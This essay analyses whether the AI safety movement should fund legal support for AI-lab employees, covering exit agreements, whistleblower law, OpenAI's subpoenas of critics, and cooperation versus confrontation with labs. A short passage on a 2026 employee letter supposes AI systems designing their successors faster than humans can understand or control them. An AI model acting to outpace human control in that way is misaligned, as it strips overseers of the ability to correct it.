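The 2024 letter links employees' legal actions to SB 53. Lessig represented its signatories, and the California working group whose report shaped the law cited their demands. Signatory William Saunders also testified to the US Senate in September 2024 that whistleblowers urgently needed better protection. But an earlier California bill, SB 1047, already had whistleblower provisions when the legislature passed it in August 2024. The governor vetoed it the following month. Legislators would probably have included similar provisions in SB 53 even if nobody had signed the letter.

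Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a useful comparison because no lawyer or donor is known to have been involved. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described alarm in Congress within days. The next month, Coxon testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

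The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) gave Coxon's post too much credit for uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, which it said years of hearings had failed to do. Grassley's whistleblower bill had attracted support from both parties more than a year earlier. Even so, Coxon got more attention from lawmakers in a week than any of the lawsuits or complaints did. His warning was general, so he needed no documents or protected channel. An employee whose warning rests on confidential test results can't do the same without risking a lawsuit.

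All of these changes were public, so they are a poor sample of what lawyers do, which includes confidential advice and negotiation that outsiders rarely learn about. If Ruth's lawyer persuaded her lab to accept a plain release, legal support would have been necessary for that result, but the lab would have no reason to announce it and would still give other departing employees the old contract.

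## Whether supporting employees makes the movement an opponent of the labs

When Ruth's lawyer persuades her lab to accept a release without a promise of silence, the lab gives up a promise that a court might not have enforced anyway. Its managers could see this as a fair correction to a bad contract, or as outsiders turning their staff against them. The AI safety movement has good reason to care which view they take, because many of its members work at the labs or test the labs' models, which they can do only with the labs' permission.

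### Consent and cost

An action is cooperative if the company consents to it, even if it harms the company's interests. It is adversarial if the company does not consent and the action harms its interests or threatens to. Some actions are neither. For example, a professor who summarises a lab's published test results for her students does not ask the lab's permission, but she does not harm its interests either.

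| Action | Does the lab consent? | Does the lab bear a cost? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research inside a lab | Yes | Salaries and computing power | Cooperative |
| Outside testing by agreement | Yes | Staff time, sometimes an embarrassing result | Cooperative |
| Free exit advice | Nobody asks it | Often none | Usually neither |
| A complaint to a regulator | No | Lawyers' time, possibly a fine | Adversarial |
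| A lawsuit | No | Legal fees, disclosure of documents, possibly damages | Adversarial |
| A protest outside its offices | No | Security and bad publicity, often minor | Adversarial |

The questions about cost and consent are both necessary. A safety team costs a lab far more than a small protest does, but the lab chose to hire the team. The lab doesn't consent to exit advice for departing employees, just as it doesn't consent to a lawsuit, but the advice may cost it nothing.

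An action can be adversarial without being hostile or unfair. Ruth can admire her lab and still tell California's Attorney General about the missing outside experts. If the lab broke the law, it should face the consequences of her complaint.

### Why exit advice is a hard case

Suppose Ruth's lab had offered her an ordinary exit agreement, with three months' pay in return for a release of claims. She shows it to a lawyer who advises her for free, and the lawyer tells her it is fair. She signs it without the lab learning that she sought advice.

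Ruth and the lab have a real dispute over her shares, but if the lab accepts a plain release, it gives up only a promise it may have had no right to. The lab may even benefit, because the lawyer has talked her out of leaking the test results. The advice leads to adversarial action only if the lab refuses and she sues.

Since California makes employers tell departing staff that they may consult a lawyer, a lab there can hardly call the advice hostile.

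Labs might worry more about why someone is paying for the lawyer. One commenter on *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* wondered whether the purpose was to win goodwill among former OpenAI staff, who were likely to join other AI companies. Others in the discussion mainly wanted to learn what former staff knew about the company. Ruth's lawyer owes her the same advice no matter who pays, but her lab would be warier of a donor who wanted information.

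The lab would also have some reason to be wary of LASST, whose founder is helping to sue five AI companies. A letter from LASST about Ruth's shares could look like the start of a larger case. A charity that only advises employees is easier for a lab to accept. Paying for that advice does not make the movement an opponent of the labs, though a donor who pays for a lawsuit does become an opponent of one lab in that dispute.

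### Alexander's case for cooperation

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander asked why the AI safety movement did not treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He imagined Exxon and Greenpeace belonging to one community and going to the same parties. He found the closeness between the AI safety movement and the AI companies just as odd, but thought the case for turning against the companies was weak.

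His first concern was access. The labs had safety teams, funded them well and let them study the latest models, and he feared the movement would lose all this if it declared itself the labs' opponent. That risk is real for a group like METR, which can't do its job without the labs' cooperation. But the movement is made up of many organisations, and the labs can tell them apart. OpenAI brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in two years after the SEC complaint and Lessig's work for his clients. Nobody knows whether it would have done so if METR had been paying for the complaint.

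Alexander also worried that the movement could alienate AI researchers, whom it needs as recruits. Most of those outside it were neutral or mildly friendly, but if it tried to stop their work, they might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. This is a reasonable argument against shaming people for their jobs, but it favours offering exit advice, because a researcher who gets free help with a bad contract is more likely to think well of whoever provided it.

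Another hope was that friendly labs would agree to joint rules. Alexander knew of a team asking them to adopt a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and the labs were listening. He disliked the idea of regulation that helped the biggest companies by shutting out their rivals, but he could accept it if it forced those companies to go slowly. Since then, Anthropic has supported SB 53, while OpenAI asked California's governor for changes that the bill's supporters thought would severely weaken it.

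His most important premise was that pressure falls hardest on the most careful companies. Shaming works only on people who can feel ashamed, and in 2022 he thought that meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, China or less careful companies such as Facebook would take the lead. He asked readers whether they would rather OpenAI built superintelligent AI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He had invented the dates, and he admitted that a thirty-year delay might change the answer, because safety research could achieve so much in that time.

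Legal pressure can avoid this problem better than shame can. SB 53 binds every large developer, including those that shame doesn't affect, and Devin Kim is suing xAI, which few people consider the most careful lab. But legal support depends on employees who are willing to come forward, and labs that hire people who worry about safety have more of them. Eleven of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 letter came from OpenAI, and none came from Meta or xAI. To avoid punishing labs for hiring such people, donors would have to make a special effort to reach staff at other labs.

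### The case for confrontation

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks effective altruists have been much too friendly to AI companies. In his view they have been too eager to work there, too willing to fund the companies' own safety research and too afraid of upsetting the people in charge. He has noticed that ordinary people are baffled when people who believe AI could kill everyone help to build it. After a shake-up at OpenAI that he thought had pushed out the people arguing for safety, he called for a more confrontational and political strategy. He wants to use moral stigma but not violence, which he thinks nearly always damages a cause.

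Miller is right that the movement's position is hard to explain, but it isn't contradictory. An engineer can believe that a reactor is dangerous and still take a job making it safer.

Remmelt Ellen (2024) argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that doing this work at a lab does more harm than good. He doubts that safety methods can keep up with models that other engineers are constantly making more complex. He also argues that the research helps labs sell products, and that managers under competitive pressure can order safety staff to do other work. He says that looking serious about safety makes it easier for a lab to recruit idealists, lobby politicians and attract customers, which he calls "safety-washing".

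Ellen had asked 80,000 Hours, a careers charity close to effective altruism, to stop advertising jobs at the labs. It removed one listing but kept most of the others. A staff member replied that for some readers a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best career step. Another commenter argued that if worried people turned these jobs down, the labs would hire people who cared less, and the safety-washing would continue with nobody inside arguing for caution. That argument holds only if the worried people who join keep their views and the lab listens to them.

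Ellen openly wants insiders to supply evidence for lawsuits and court orders against the labs, and says that even a list of the copyrighted works in a lab's training data would be very useful. He sensibly advised anyone considering this to see a lawyer first, since California's whistleblower laws would not protect an employee who gave such a list to publishers. Legal support for this purpose is adversarial. If a lab suspected every lawyer offering free help of sharing Ellen's aims, it would have reason to see even legal advice to departing employees as a threat.

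PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, rejects the idea that some labs deserve gentler treatment. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of its American branch complained that some people in the movement still divide the companies into good guys and bad guys, although all of them are in the same race. He had learned from working in environmental policy not to trust an industry's account of itself. If he is right, Alexander has much less reason to fear hurting the most careful labs.

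### What 17 people in the field thought

Some researchers who work closely with the labs have doubts too. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Three complained that the field was too cozy with the big AI companies. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, although concern about safety had helped to inspire all three.

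The three who complained about coziness gave two reasons. Safety researchers at a lab may want their employer to win the race, and their contracts limit what they can say about the company, in some cases for life. One of the 17, Adam Gleave, wanted more voices from outside the companies, for example from universities, and more willingness to criticise labs that do too little.

The other 14 may also have been unhappy with the relationship without saying so, because the interviewer asked a general question about the movement's mistakes and counted the people who brought up each one. The interviewer chose people partly for their seniority, their range of opinion and how easy they were to reach. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, was available. All the interviews took place before OpenAI's exit agreements became public, and some of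 the 17 may have become more critical since.

Daniel Filan, another of the 17, described a choice between an inside game, in which people join companies to influence them, and an outside game, in which they pressure companies from a distance. He thought AI safety mostly played the inside game and environmentalists mostly the outside one. He worried about how close the field was to the labs but found it hard to tell which approach works.

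### Protests, and whether both approaches can work together

Public pressure on the labs grew in 2025. Activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against superintelligent AI, targeting the labs instead of governments. Michael Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week. He had been to a short PauseAI protest and thought a company could easily ignore it.

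Later that year, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist, who was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group opposed to superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Before the lockdown, the researcher Anton Leicht had warned that a popular movement would associate reasonable safety organisations with protesters whom the public sees as crackpots.

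The inside game has had successes, but some didn't last. Transformer credits it with a transparency regime in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, with parts of the EU's AI Act and with the staffing of Britain's AI Security Institute. President Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its Act. A network of political funds with more than $100 million, backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman among others, also set out to defeat candidates who oppose a pro-AI agenda, and a few well-placed experts may not be enough to counter it.

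Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks a movement can benefit from using many tactics at once. Her example is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the roadblocks, but Social Change Lab found that they greatly raised interest in home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Rogers acknowledges that radicals can also harm a whole movement, particularly if they are violent. PauseAI's British leader prefers the example of the campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with mass support.

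Neither example applies easily to AI safety. Insulate Britain wanted warmer homes, which hardly anyone opposes in principle. The abolitionists took twenty years from founding their committee to get the 1807 Act, and many people in AI safety don't expect to have that long. The more useful lesson for legal support is that a charity can advise employees while another group protests, as long as the charity's clients don't have to join the protest and the lab can see that the two groups are separate.

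### How the pursuit of influence looks from outside

Even polite, cooperative work can provoke opposition. Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) warned that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, keeps some research secret and favours people who share its worries for jobs and grants. Without accusing anyone of selfishness, Ngo argued that outsiders can't check a group's motives, so they resist it if they see it gaining power.

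Ngo disclosed that he worked at OpenAI when he wrote this, and he added that the big AI companies also strongly seek power. He recommended work that informs the public or prevents power from becoming concentrated, because people are less likely to see such work as a power grab.

Legal support for employees can look hostile to the labs or not, depending on how it is funded and how it chooses clients. If a few anonymous donors secretly chose which employees to help against which labs, outsiders would reasonably suspect a campaign to control the companies. A service that names its funders and takes clients from any lab looks much more like ordinary legal aid.

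A later reviewer of Ngo's post on LessWrong gave it a score of zero. The reviewer thought AI safety would become politically divisive as it became more prominent, at least in the United States, however tactfully the movement behaved. That may be true of elections, but it is less relevant to a legal fund, which has to satisfy judges, journalists and worried employees, all of whom may ask who funds it.

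### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, as part of its court battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas demanding documents from some of its nonprofit critics. They included Encode, a policy group that had three full-time staff, and the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring.

*OpenAI #15* (Mowshowitz, 2025), a post very critical of the company, reproduces statements from both sides and the text of OpenAI's demands. A sheriff's deputy brought one of the demands to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. At the time, California's legislators were still debating SB 53, which Encode supported. OpenAI asked for every document Encode had about the bill and about OpenAI's governance, a list of its funders, and any communications with Musk or Meta. Calvin says that Musk has never funded Encode or spoken to its staff,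 and that the demand covered his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode refused to hand those over, and he says OpenAI never answered its objection.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had quickly filed a brief in support of Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. In April, OpenAI (2025) had told the court that Musk was running a "relentless" campaign against it through press attacks, legal claims and a sham bid for its assets. Kwon called the subpoena a routine step and said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said, as The Decoder reported, that the company had only offered "comments for harmonization with other standards".

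Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk and money, since Encode had taken Musk's side on some points. It doesn't account for the demand about SB 53, which had no obvious connection with the lawsuit. Negotiating a broad demand down is expensive and frightening for a charity with three employees, even if it is routine for OpenAI's lawyers.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, had not taken part in the Musk case. Kwon said the group had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring. Johnston said OpenAI was in effect demanding a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had talked to about the restructuring. Landymore, a writer for the technology site Futurism, reported that insurance brokers later refused to cover the Midas Project, which Johnston attributed to news coverage of the subpoena.

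The subpoenas' demand for records of conversations with former staff should worry anyone who supports lab employees. Legal privilege probably wouldn't cover anything Ruth told a campaigner. An organisation that both campaigns and gives legal advice would be wise to keep its lawyers' files separate from its other records. The subpoenas also show that a group can make an opponent without suing anyone. Encode had filed a brief in someone else's case, and the Midas Project had only campaigned.

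Some of OpenAI's critics also spoke well of its safety work. Calvin said that the company publishes safety research that deserves praise. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, admired some of its safety work but objected to what she called dishonesty and intimidation in its policy work.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR shows how much an outsider can learn with a lab's consent. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sent a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including results for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding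 Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes terms that let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

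METR still criticised Anthropic. In May, it found that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR access three months later anyway. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR then agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

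This is good evidence for Alexander's premise about access, and against the fear that groups given access always stay silent. No protester could have seen the same data. But Anthropic decided whether to invite METR and what the public could read afterwards. If the redacted evidence were alarming, readers would have to rely on METR's description of it, or on an employee willing to take it to an official.

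Financial and personal ties complicate such work. METR took no money from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. METR's leader, Beth Barnes, and its head of policy, Chris Painter, both used to work at OpenAI. Painter said he had never signed the exit agreement, though, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*.

Donors also have ties to the labs. Alexander wrote in 2022 that most of the $580 million Anthropic had just raised came from effective altruists and rationalists, a closely related community. Some lab employees have promised to give much of their equity to charity. A charity that expects such a gift would receive less if a lawsuit it funded reduced the lab's value. An employee choosing a lawyer would want to know whether the charity paying for the lawyer expects such a gift, though expecting one doesn't make the charity dishonest.

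### The letter from lab employees

In July 2026 many lab employees publicly adopted one of the movement's main concerns. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatories, all employees of companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that a day later it had 1,224 signatories and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

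The signatories worried that AI systems might soon design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it. The labs therefore want rules that bind everyone at once and a way to check compliance. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, the first leading lab to do so explicitly, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

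Two of the biggest companies endorsed the letter even though they would lose a great deal in a real slowdown, which is close to the cooperation Alexander hoped for from friendly labs. Someone who shares Ellen's suspicions could answer that the companies give up nothing by endorsing a letter and look responsible for doing it. The companies can refute that only by supporting a specific rule that would hold them back. Johnston was more generous, although OpenAI had subpoenaed him the year before. He told Nolan that such strong agreement among bitter rivals was a warning people should take seriously.

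The 2026 letter also shows how much easier it is for employees to speak when their employer agrees with them. The 2024 letter asked the labs to give up some of their power over critics, and only seven people signed it by name. The 2026 letter criticised no employer, and a copy of the list saved on the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 867 named signatories. It also shows 267 anonymous ones, so nearly a quarter withheld their names even though some of their own bosses had signed.

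## Whether such action was possible earlier

OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise silence by 2017 and tied those promises to vested equity from 2019, but hardly anyone offered the staff legal help until May 2024. Blaming people in the AI safety movement for the delay is fair only if they could have acted sooner.

### Five conditions

An outsider could help an employee like Ruth only if:

- someone outside the company knew the terms or could find them out
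- an employee was willing to be a client
- the law gave her a ground for objecting
- a lawyer was available, with money to pay for the work if necessary
- the movement was willing to anger a lab.

The lack of a condition needed for action is a good excuse only if nobody could have supplied it by trying. A charity can't quickly make a legal contract clause illegal, for example, however hard it works. Suppose two charities failed to help engineers who left a lab in 2022, and neither knew the terms of the engineers' contracts. The first had asked several of the engineers, who all refused to talk, while the second had never asked. Only the first has a good excuse, because the second might have learned the terms by asking.

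The AI safety movement could decide whether it was willing to act. Its members may have had wise reasons not to anger a lab, but their reluctance didn't make earlier action impossible.

A public campaign about a secret contract usually needs someone who will describe the contract, but a donor can fund private legal advice without knowing the terms, because the employee shows her papers to the lawyer. OpenAI's secrecy clause bound only people who had signed it, so an employee who had received a release but not signed it could take it to a lawyer immediately.

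### When each legal ground became available

| Ground | Available from |
|---|---|
| A company must give something new in return for a new promise | Long before OpenAI existed |
| SEC rule against impeding reports to the agency | August 2011 |
| Immunity for showing trade secrets to a lawyer or official | May 2016 |
| California's section 12964.5, as applied to exit agreements | January 2022 |
| The labor board's decision on severance agreements | February 2023 |
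| SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic risks | January 2026 |

An employee therefore always had some ground for objecting to the exit agreement. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, written by a lawyer, used only general principles of contract law, which would have been the same five years earlier. Beth Barnes, who had signed the agreement, commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she now understood from legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. A lawyer could probably have told her something similar when she left, though perhaps less confidently.

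The law was an obstacle for employees who wanted to warn about a danger when no rule had been broken, because California didn't protect such warnings until 2026. In 2022, a donor could have done little about that except lobby.

### The verdict at four dates

| | 2019 | 2022 | November 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms known outside | No | No, but a lawyer could have seen them | No, but a lawyer could have seen them | Yes |
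| Willing client | Very unlikely | Unknown | Unknown, with some hopeful signs | Yes |
| Legal ground | Yes | Yes, and stronger | Yes, and stronger again | Yes |
| Lawyers and money | Probably | Yes, though donors were short of money by the end of the year | Yes | Yes |
| Willingness to anger a lab | Little sign of it | Little sign of it | Growing | Yes |
| Possible help | Advice on joining papers | Private advice | Private advice, perhaps a public case | All kinds |

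### 2019

In March 2019, OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, which let it offer investors and staff a limited share of future profits. The rule that staff could lose vested units dates from the same year. If OpenAI followed the usual vesting schedule, someone who received units that spring would not have owned any until 2020. Before then, almost nobody was in Ruth's position, and donors could not have changed that.

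Before the employee accepted the job, a careful lawyer could still have read the joining papers and asked to see the general release they mentioned. Business Insider notes that tech workers often accept lower starting salaries in exchange for equity that could be worth millions later. Someone making that trade had good reason to ask how she might lose the equity, but the question would have seemed less urgent while nobody knew what the equity would be worth.

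The movement also had sympathizers on the nonprofit's board, which was supposed to supervise the company. Tasha McCauley, who later voted to fire Altman, had joined the board in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). A director could have asked for the staff contracts. There is no public evidence that any director did, or that the board knew what the release contained.

### 2022

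By 2022 some people had left OpenAI on bad terms. Willison (2023), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted a New York Times report that the researchers who later founded Anthropic had first asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out, and left when that failed. They had a motive to object to the exit agreement, but they also had a new company to run, and they were poor candidates for a test case if Piper was right that Anthropic's leaders probably had mutual clauses.

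Less senior staff would have made better clients, and California's rule on exit agreements now covered them. Suppose Ruth had left her lab in June 2022 with a week to sign her exit agreement. A lawyer could have told her that the lab was offering her nothing new and that the clause lacked the sentence California required. She could then have proposed a plain release, without a campaign and without anyone in the movement needing to know.

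Money was not the obstacle for most of that year, but in November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and grants from its charitable fund stopped. Nonlinear, a small charity in the movement, offered emergency help to grantees who could get by with less than $10,000, and warned that some faced an "existential financial crisis". A new legal fund would have had trouble raising millions that winter. But 100 consultations at $4,000 each, the cost of Ruth's first, would have come to $400,000, about what Psst later started with.

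Private advice was therefore possible in 2022, at least for people still deciding whether to sign. It is unknown whether they would have accepted it, because nobody is known to have made a general offer. It might also have changed little, perhaps helping a dozen people escape the clause while OpenAI kept giving it to everyone else. A lawyer can't publish a client's papers without the client's permission, and a client who had just negotiated a better deal would have had good reason to keep quiet about it.

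### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Much of the detail came out in May 2026, when Musk's lawsuit went to trial. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed Altman, testified that the decision began when Ilya Sutskever, a fellow director and OpenAI's chief scientist, confided his concerns to her. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she described a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman denied being dishonest.

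The board misjudged the staff. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman came back, and Sutskever signed it too. He later testified that he had been trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

It is hard to say whether anyone at OpenAI would have wanted a lawyer at that point. The Star's *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023) cites a person familiar with the directors' thinking who said that employees had approached the directors warily, fearing what would happen if Altman found out. People in that position may especially need a lawyer but be too frightened to call one. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at the company during the crisis, testified that she had worried about the new directors' lack of safety experience, but she stayed for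 another year.

A more intriguing piece of evidence is an anonymous letter dated 21 November, supposedly from former employees. It said that many of them had "remained silent for fear of repercussions", asked the board to collect private statements from people who had left and to protect their identities, and gave an email address. If it was genuine, it came from the kind of people a legal fund would want to reach, but Gizmodo found no evidence that it was real and warned that it might be a hoax. The letter doesn't mention exit agreements, but this proves little, because people who had signed one were not allowed to mention it.

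By then the labor board's decision had added to the legal grounds for objecting. OpenAI's directors had also given people an obvious reason to ask questions by saying they couldn't trust its chief executive. Another clue came in February 2024, when William Saunders resigned from the team working on control of future AI systems. Asked why, he said "no comment", and people on LessWrong discussed what that might mean. A lawyer who offered to read exit papers for free that winter would have had a fair chance of seeing OpenAI's release before Kokotajlo wrote about it in May.

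### Ideas for pushing back

Soon after Altman's return, someone whose job was to be a friendly face of AI safety posted an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum. The author thought the movement had been too friendly to AI companies, especially OpenAI. It had spent tens of millions of dollars and nearly a decade trying to win OpenAI's goodwill, believing that board seats would give it influence. It had also avoided valuable actions because they might look hostile. The author admitted to being as guilty of this as anyone.

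The post proposed measured resistance while keeping good relations where possible. It listed four ideas:

- an open letter about Altman's conduct
- a thorough investigation of the allegations against him, perhaps by a professional firm that a donor would hire
- encouraging officials to look harder at OpenAI and Microsoft
- gentle but probing conversations with friends who had signed the staff letter.

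The list didn't include legal help for employees, although two of its ideas depended on employees talking. An investigator would have wanted to interview former staff, many of whom were bound by the exit agreement. The author presumably didn't know this, but could still have guessed that people accusing a powerful chief executive might need a lawyer.

One commenter replied that Altman was a very experienced political player who had just outmanoeuvred two senior effective altruists. The commenter thought more attempts would probably backfire and that people should pick easier fights first. Another answered that the directors had lost inside a company full of people with money or careers at stake, while politicians had different incentives and the public increasingly favoured regulation. On LessWrong, a reader pointed out that announcing moves in a comment section gave the other side time to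 prepare.

Some readers doubted that the crisis was about safety at all. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days during it, said he saw no significant difference between Altman's views on AI's dangers and the board's. If he is right, a campaign accusing Altman of purging safety advocates would have begun with a claim that many of his employees thought was false.

The warning about backfiring is a good argument against the open letter and the investigation, but a weak one against exit advice, which doesn't require anyone to outmanoeuvre Altman or know why the board fired him. Reading a contract for a departing engineer is close to the easier fight the commenter recommended.

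### May 2024

All five conditions held by 18 May 2024. Kokotajlo had met the two hardest himself, by being willing to speak and by making part of the terms known. Piper's summary of the terms then spread well beyond the AI safety movement within a day, and Willison (2024) was among those who reposted it. People on the Effective Altruism Forum were looking for lawyers and offering money, though OpenAI was already backing down.

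### Secrecy or friendliness

One explanation for the delay is that secrecy made earlier action impossible, since donors could not fund a challenge to a clause they didn't know about. The other is that people in the movement were too friendly towards the labs to ask about such clauses.

Secrecy explains why there was no public campaign, but not why nobody offered confidential advice, which could have uncovered the terms. Some people had also left without signing the agreement, so they had not promised in it to keep quiet. Kokotajlo was not the only former employee to do this, and Holden Karnofsky, a former director, has said he didn't sign an agreement either. It isn't clear how many of these people had seen the document.

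Anthropic made its admission about its own severance agreements once LessWrong users began discussing them, which also suggests that asking could work. But Anthropic had good reason to be frank just after OpenAI's scandal. OpenAI might have refused to answer the same question in 2022, though even a refusal would have been informative.

A dispute in 2023 makes it harder to argue that nobody had thought about legal costs. That September, *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (Pace, 2023) reported former employees' complaints about how Nonlinear had treated them. Nonlinear disputed 85 claims in the post. It had threatened to sue Ben Pace and Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, for libel if they published it uncorrected.

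Readers asked whether Lightcone had insurance against such lawsuits, and one said it would be sad if there were no easy way to protect whistleblowers from the cost of defending themselves. Lightcone replied that its budget of $3 million to $4 million a year would probably absorb a lawsuit and that it could raise more. It had looked into insurance but found it a nuisance to arrange and doubted that the insurer would pay. Someone else had found insurance easy to get. Others pointed out that a lawyer's threat can frighten people into silence even when they are telling the truth.

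Two months before OpenAI's board crisis, people in the movement were discussing how legal costs keep employees quiet and who should pay those costs. But the discussion was about a tiny charity, and nobody seems to have asked the same questions about a lab with hundreds of staff. This fits the idea that friendliness toward the companies hindered action. It also fits the secrecy explanation, because Lightcone could publish the email containing Nonlinear's threat, while OpenAI's threat was in a contract that its signatories couldn't mention.

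Not everyone was friendly to OpenAI. In May 2023 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch called for "less vilification of OpenAI" (Critch (2023), *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*), which suggests that some people were already harsh about the company. But people with money, lawyers or contacts among OpenAI's staff didn't act, and they had the most to lose by offending the company.

A more charitable view is that working from inside made sense while the movement was small. One forum commenter argued that it was reasonable to focus on influencing companies directly while persuading the public to worry about AI looked extremely hard, and that outside pressure became worthwhile only when circumstances changed. This is a fair defence of not organising protests in 2019, but a weaker defence of not offering legal advice to departing employees, which needs only one lawyer and one client, however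 few people are worried about AI.

Barnes's experience points to another reason for the delay. She had signed the agreement without thinking that its terms mattered much. If many other signers felt the same way, they wouldn't have looked for a lawyer, and free legal help might have gone unused for a long time.

Secrecy is a good excuse for the movement's failure to campaign before May 2024. Its failure to offer advice from 2022, and especially after November 2023, seems better explained by friendliness toward the companies and a lack of curiosity. That judgement assumes nobody offered advice because no offer is known, but a lawyer who quietly helped someone leave OpenAI in 2022 would have left no public trace.

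### What earlier action might have cost

The movement could have lost its influence on the board sooner. In October 2023 Altman tried to have Toner removed over a research paper she co-wrote that included some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He was reportedly worried about how a director's criticism would look to regulators while the company was under investigation. OpenAI said the account of his conversations with directors differed significantly from his memory of them. If a mildly critical paper could put a director's seat at risk, a lawsuit funded by the movement in 2022 might have done so a year earlier. Alexander's fear in 2022 that the movement would lose its access to the labs was reasonable at the time.

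An early challenge could also have made the contract worse for later employees. If Ruth's lawyer had told a lab in a private letter in 2022 that it was giving her nothing new in return for her silence, the lab could have added $1,000 and a mutual promise to every later agreement, which would probably have made the clause enforceable. The lab would have had little reason to drop the clause, because newspapers were not yet covering the issue.

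Critics also attract hostility. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's Jason Kwon and the White House adviser David Sacks were suggesting that some AI safety advocates served their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes. Groups that spoke to Zeff saw this as an attempt to intimidate them. People would have believed the accusation more easily in the winter of 2022, just after one of the movement's biggest donors was arrested for fraud.

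Waiting also had disadvantages, because more people signed every year and legal claims expire. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit, finding that he had brought it too late. An employee who signed in 2019 and asked a court years later to undo the agreement might have faced the same defence.

None of these burdens would have been large for a lawyer who only answered questions from people leaving a lab, so they are better reasons for not having sued than for not having offered advice.

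The people who made these choices can fairly be judged by what they could have found out at the time with little effort, but not by how things turned out. A friend who was leaving OpenAI in 2022 could have shown an unsigned release to a lawyer. But nobody could have known then that OpenAI would back down within a day of a news story, and it might not have done so before ChatGPT made it famous. Nor did anyone know that the directors the movement had worked hard to place would lose their seats in a week. Someone who valued those seats highly in 2022 may have made a sensible bet and lost.
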